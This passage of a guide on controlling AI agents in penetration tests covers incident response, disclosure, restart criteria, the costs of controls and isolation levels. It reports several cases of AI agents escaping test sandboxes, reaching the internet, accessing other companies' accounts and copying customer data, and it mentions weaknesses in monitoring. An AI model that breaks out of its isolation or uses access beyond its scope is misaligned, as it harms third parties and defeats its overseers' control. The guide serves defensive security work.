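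5. **Clean up at the client.** Freezing the worker doesn't stop a program that the agent has started on the shop's server. The lab sends Haddad a list, taken from the log, of every file, account and process the agent created there. He disconnects the server or ends the processes, and changes the payment password.

### Whom to tell, and when

The payment provider needs to hear about the login the same day, even though the lab doesn't yet know how it happened. The lab prepares a form for this before the engagement and fills it in during the rehearsal:

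```yaml
what_happened: our test system probably logged in to your service without permission
when: 15:12 to 15:19 UTC
came_from: 203.0.113.20, a server of the shop
account: the shop's payment account
seen_or_changed: settings viewed; no changes found so far
done_so_far: test stopped at 15:21; the shop is changing the password
not_yet_known: whether the session is still open
contact: Ruth Lindqvist, with a direct telephone number
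```

The lab and the shop agreed beforehand who would make this decision. They should also have a lawyer write down which authorities and customers they would have to notify, and how quickly, since this depends on the country and the data.

A company may not be able to identify the source of a breach by itself. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes the case of WorkOS, an American technology company. An AI security tool that a researcher was testing left its test environment and copied WorkOS's customer data. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the mass download had ended. The researcher later came forward, and WorkOS and an independent firm confirmed his account using technical evidence he supplied. He said he had deleted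 the data. A lab in this position should seal the data and ask the affected company before deleting it, because the company may need to know exactly whose records were copied.

Public disclosure doesn't have to be as fast as these private calls, but it is often very slow. The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. The count excludes incidents that nobody made public, so it may make the industry look better than it is.

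Notifications may also continue for months as investigators search older runs. OpenAI (2026) reported in late July that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

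### Before a restart

OpenAI made its first restart two days after it opened the July incident, and a day later the agents were back on the internet, even though the known weakness had been repaired. A lab should therefore test the property it cares about. For the shop, that means testing that nothing on the worker can reach a system outside the scope by any route.

In a second incident, in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports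 that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. METR and the research group Redwood separately reported weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

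Fixing a fault in a test's isolation doesn't reveal what happened before the fix. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that the company corrected such a fault in its tests the same day. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all since disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw.

For the shop, the agent may start again only when all of these are true:

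- The lab can trace the login from the agent's command to the payment provider, or has removed every route that could explain it.
- The outbound checks pass again, and a colleague who tried to get out by other routes has failed.
- Somebody has searched the lab's earlier runs, including those for other clients, for the same pattern.
- The worker, credentials and agent memory are new.
- Haddad and a colleague who is not working on the test have both signed.

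If the lab can't meet these conditions by the following Friday, Lindqvist finishes the test by hand or asks the shop for new dates.

The rehearsal reveals two faults. The agent's token for the code repository still works 20 minutes after the stop, because the repository checks only the expiry date. When the lab calls Haddad back on the emergency number, the call goes to voicemail. The lab shortens the token's lifetime to ten minutes, and Haddad has the number forwarded to whoever is on duty. They repeat both steps on Monday at 8:30, before the agent sends its first packet.

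## What the controls cost and how to choose among them

When the agent sends its first packet on Monday morning, the lab has already spent days on the shop's test. It has built a worker and an egress proxy, written a scope file, opened accounts and rehearsed an emergency. More work follows with every request that Lindqvist approves and every finding she checks. The lab can spread some of these costs over many clients, but others come back each time:

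| Cost | What the lab pays once | What it pays again |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Building the worker's master image, proxy, credential broker and log server | Scope file, accounts and outbound checks for each engagement; new settings for each new tool |
| Waiting for approvals | Sorting actions into automatic, approved and forbidden | A pause for the agent and an interruption for a person with every request |
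| Capability lost to restrictions | Nothing | Weaknesses that the agent misses or finds too late, in every test |
| Expert time spent checking | Writing test programs that work for several clients | Time for every finding, script and package |

Sandboxing, in the first row, needs some work even after the initial setup. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. Monitoring costs money with every action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitors add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models they monitor, though this varies a lot by type of work.

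Lost capability is the hardest effect of a control to notice, because a weakness the agent missed doesn't appear in any log. The lab can estimate it by planting ten known weaknesses in its rehearsal copy of the shop and comparing how many the agent finds in several runs with the control and several without. Peters-Gill and colleagues made this kind of comparison for CaMeL. None of the sources cited here does so for an egress proxy, a credential broker or an approval gate in a penetration test, so a lab that wants those numbers would have to measure them itself.

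### A day with 400 commands

Suppose the agent issues 400 commands in a day and Lindqvist spends 30 seconds approving each one, which takes 200 minutes. Now suppose better isolation makes 380 of those commands safe to run without her approval, and she spends two minutes on each of the other 20. Approvals then take 40 minutes. She saves 160 minutes and spends four times as long on each risky request.

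Approvals take up the agent's time as well as hers, because the agent sits idle until she looks at the screen. If she does other work and answers each request after five minutes on average, an agent that makes one request at a time would wait 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, for 400 approvals and 100 minutes for 20. To avoid that delay with 400 requests, she has to sit at the screen all day, which means the lab is paying a full-time tester just to approve requests.

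If the isolation took two working days (960 minutes) to build, the lab would recover that time after six days of testing. The shop's test lasts five days, so the lab would reach that point on the first day of its next engagement.

The figure of 380 is an assumption that depends on the work. Isolation makes a command safe to run without approval only if any damage stays on the worker, as when the agent sorts scan results or writes a script. On a day when the agent mostly tries to exploit weaknesses, far more than 20 requests would need a decision.

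### Does isolation make people faster?

A boundary can remove the need for a person to review every action. A Python script on a tester's own laptop might read her email, so somebody should look at it before it runs. Much less can go wrong on a disposable machine that holds no secrets and can reach only the shop. NVIDIA makes the same argument about networks, where a short list of permitted destinations spares people from approving each connection.

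Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code, but Anthropic does not explain how it measured this. In the example, the same reduction would leave 64 requests a day, about three times the assumed 20. At two minutes each, they would take 128 minutes. Lindqvist would save 72 minutes a day and recover the two days of setup only during the fourteenth day of testing. The setup would still be worthwhile for a lab with regular work.

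Anthropic counted requests but gave no figure for time saved. Even a large drop in requests could save little time, because the requests that disappear may be the ones people already approved in a second without reading.

The closest figure on output concerns auto mode, in which a second model checks Claude Code's commands in place of a person. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting). Anthropic sells the product and does not describe assigning anyone to it at random, so the busiest teams may have adopted it first. The figure makes it plausible that fewer interruptions lead to more finished work, but because it concerns a checker rather than isolation, it doesn't show how much a sandbox would add.

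Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to more accidents. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough because it covers only flagged sessions, another model graded them, and users chose their own mode. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off, and for those users the realistic alternative to a sandbox is no check at all.

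### Where checking limits the gain

A lab would like to know how many more vulnerabilities its testers find in a week with an agent's help. Lin and colleagues had professionals and agents test the same university network separately, so their study doesn't measure this. The most detailed long-term measurement of people working with AI comes from software development.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer with AI. The company had reached that goal ten months later, when the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

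The tools account for only part of this. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting with AI, and with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools and kept rising with use. The tools weren't randomly assigned, and two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% to 18%, with a lot of uncertainty. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also describe the company as close to an ideal case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and plenty of new code. The gain in its older code was small and could have been due to chance.

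The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

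Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes than before, although He and colleagues point out that this measure of quality misses many defects and incidents.

A security lab can copy the part of this solution that works as automated review, by replaying findings on a clean worker so that Lindqvist has fewer false ones to read. The lab can't copy the silent approvals, because Haddad is paying for Lindqvist's judgement and his developers will act on whatever she signs.

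Some invented numbers show how firmly checking caps the gain. Say that a test like the shop's takes 40 hours by hand, with 25 hours of searching for weaknesses and 15 hours of confirming them and writing the report:

| | Searching | Checking and writing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 25 hours | 15 hours | 40 hours | – |
| Agent cuts searching to a fifth | 5 hours | 15 hours | 20 hours | 2 times |
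| Agent searches at no cost in human time | 0 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours | 2.7 times |
| Agent cuts searching to a fifth, but false findings add 10 hours | 5 hours | 25 hours | 30 hours | 1.3 times |

A faster agent cannot speed this lab up more than 2.7 times unless checking also takes less time. Once the agent does most of the searching, the lab will probably gain more from a better reproduction test than from a better model.

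### What halted work cost OpenAI and Anthropic

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped all research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI wrote that it had also moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

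OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts estimated the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate leaves out salaries and the delayed research, which may well have cost more. *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the 11-day pause after the September incident then stopped both training and internal use of the most advanced models.

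Anthropic's July incidents also led it to pause outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

Failed isolation was only one of OpenAI's reasons to slow down. Its next model, Astra, also appeared to have dangerous hacking abilities. Forlini reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

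Prevention also took staff time and delayed other work. In April, three months before it learned of its incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide drive to improve security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. Separately, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

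None of that effort covered the outside test environments where the July incidents happened. An outbound test before each run would have exposed the fault there in minutes. OpenAI's agents got out by combining several previously unknown flaws, which no such simple test would have found. Ziv Karliner, whose company Pillar Security works on the security of AI agents, concedes in SC Media that "we don't know what preventing the incident would have cost". The 2026 incidents therefore can't show that controls in general are worth their cost, only that some very cheap ones were missing.

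Roughly, a control is worth using if it takes fewer hours per engagement than it saves on average. The average saving is the number of hours an incident would take to handle, multiplied by how much the control reduces the chance of one. Suppose the lab would spend 480 hours on investigation, calls, legal advice and searches through old runs if the agent strayed into the payment provider's systems. An outbound test that takes half an hour is then worth running if it prevents one such incident in 960 engagements. Having a colleague watch the agent for three full days takes 24 hours, so it would have to prevent one in 20.

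Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the comparison still separates the cheap controls from the expensive ones. It leaves out the payment provider's losses, which don't appear in the lab's accounts, so a lab that counts only its own hours will choose too few controls.

### Control levels for four jobs

A lab might also use a model for jobs other than the shop engagement. NVIDIA advises organisations to fit its controls to their own use and risk tolerance. In practice, the choice depends on what the agent could damage, whether anyone could repair the damage, and who would suffer. The table applies NVIDIA's ratings, the practices Anthropic asks of its testing partners, and the lessons of the incidents to four common jobs. Advisories are public notices about newly discovered vulnerabilities.

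| | Summarising public advisories | Reviewing a client's source code | Testing a live client system | Measuring a new model's attack skills with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolation** | Operating-system rules; connections only to listed advisory sites | Disposable virtual machine with no internet access | Small virtual machine; egress proxy limited to the scope | Hardened virtual machines on separate hardware; no internet access; no storage shared between runs |
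| **Identity** | Own account with no access to client projects | Read-only access to one repository until the project ends | New identity for each run; secrets in a credential broker | Accounts that work only inside the test; the key to the model stays outside |
| **Data** | Public text only | Code the client has agreed to share, after a search for secrets | Labels in place of names; no customer records | Invented data and targets |
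| **Approval** | Before a summary goes to a client | Before any file leaves the machine | Before exploits, customer data and the use of found passwords | Before each series of runs; a monitor ends any run that leaves its scope |
| **Checking** | Versions and severity compared with the original notice | Each flaw reproduced on a test build | Each finding replayed on a clean worker, with a control case | Outbound test before every run; logs searched for cheating and escapes |
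| **Relax first** | Full checks of notices that nobody will act on | The separate kernel, if the agent only reads code and runs none | The labels, if the client agrees | Reading transcripts by hand when no monitor has flagged them |
| **Never relax** | Separation from client data and passwords | The block on outgoing connections | The network limit outside the worker | The tested block on internet access |

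Summarising advisories is mostly harmless. The most likely harm is that a wrong version number leads somebody to leave a vulnerable server unpatched. But a tester who asks the model which of the week's advisories affect the shop's PostgreSQL 13.4 reveals something about a client to the model's provider. An ordinary program can compare the advisories with a list of clients' software, so the model never needs the list.

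With source code, the worst outcome is theft, which nobody can undo. The orchestrator sits outside the virtual machine and passes on only the excerpts the client has agreed to share, so the machine needs no network connection. A separate kernel matters much more if the agent builds or runs the code than if it only reads it, because the project may pull in a malicious package.

On a live system, the lab can stop using the labels if Haddad consents, because they protect the shop's confidentiality and the shop may decide whether to give that up. The shop has no right to accept a risk for the payment provider, so the lab keeps the proxy however well the model has behaved so far.

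Tests of attack skills need the strictest isolation because testers deliberately remove the other protections. Anthropic adds that these tests reward a model for persistence and for probing its surroundings creatively, and that testers run them many thousands of times. OpenAI later found that the usual protections, ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, could reduce its models' tendency to attack the infrastructure more than a hundredfold on the kind of test that led to the July break-in.

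Nobody can approve each command across thousands of runs, so a monitor has to stop any run that leaves its scope. Anthropic allows for tests that need internet access to be realistic, but it first wants to work out with the tester whether the tester can reliably detect and stop such a run. A tester who can't do that should keep internet access off.

### Can a small lab do with less?

A lab of two people can't maintain a credential broker, a log server and several kinds of worker, and each additional part has settings that somebody can get wrong. The large incidents of 2026 also came from big test programmes, often with unreleased models or with safeguards switched off, whereas a small lab runs a released model a few times a month.

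People also tend to disable or bypass controls that are too slow. Anthropic reports that its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A light control is better than a heavy one if people would turn the heavy one off. The sandbox in Claude Code is a light control that Anthropic has published as free, open-source software. It needs no container, and a single command turns it on.

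Fewer runs do mean fewer chances for something to go wrong, and fewer parts mean fewer setup mistakes. But the agents that Pasquini and colleagues audited are free tools of the kind a small lab would download, and most of them gave a hostile target some access to the host. This can happen in a single engagement. The payment provider loses just as much when a small lab strays into its systems, and a two-person lab has no one to reassign when an incident stops its work.

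According to Anthropic's comparison of the isolation options for Claude Code, the free sandbox restricts only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools, its extensions and the commands that run automatically at certain moments still run directly on the tester's computer. The other options, such as a container or a virtual machine, enclose the whole program.

A small lab can use fewer parts and still keep the boundary. For the shop, it could rent a virtual machine for the week from a hosting company whose terms allow penetration tests, and run the entire agent there. The hosting company's firewall sits outside the machine, and the lab can set it to allow only the shop's addresses and the model provider. The only secret on the machine is a model key with a low spending limit. The testers approve every exploit themselves, replay every finding by hand from a second, clean machine, and delete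 both machines on Friday. They can skip the labels if the shop consents, and they don't need a second worker for scanners or a model that checks commands.

This setup is weaker than the full design. An opponent who takes over the machine gets the model key and can falsify the agent's log, so the lab should at least keep the firewall's records elsewhere. The firewall also allows traffic to the model provider, and an opponent with an account there might use that connection to steal data. The lab should therefore keep only what it needs that week on the machine.

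A small lab can't eliminate the work of checking the model's findings, however it designs its controls. If its two testers have time to confirm only ten findings, they can offer an online shop a cheaper test that covers just the checkout and customer accounts, and leave the rest of the site for another month.
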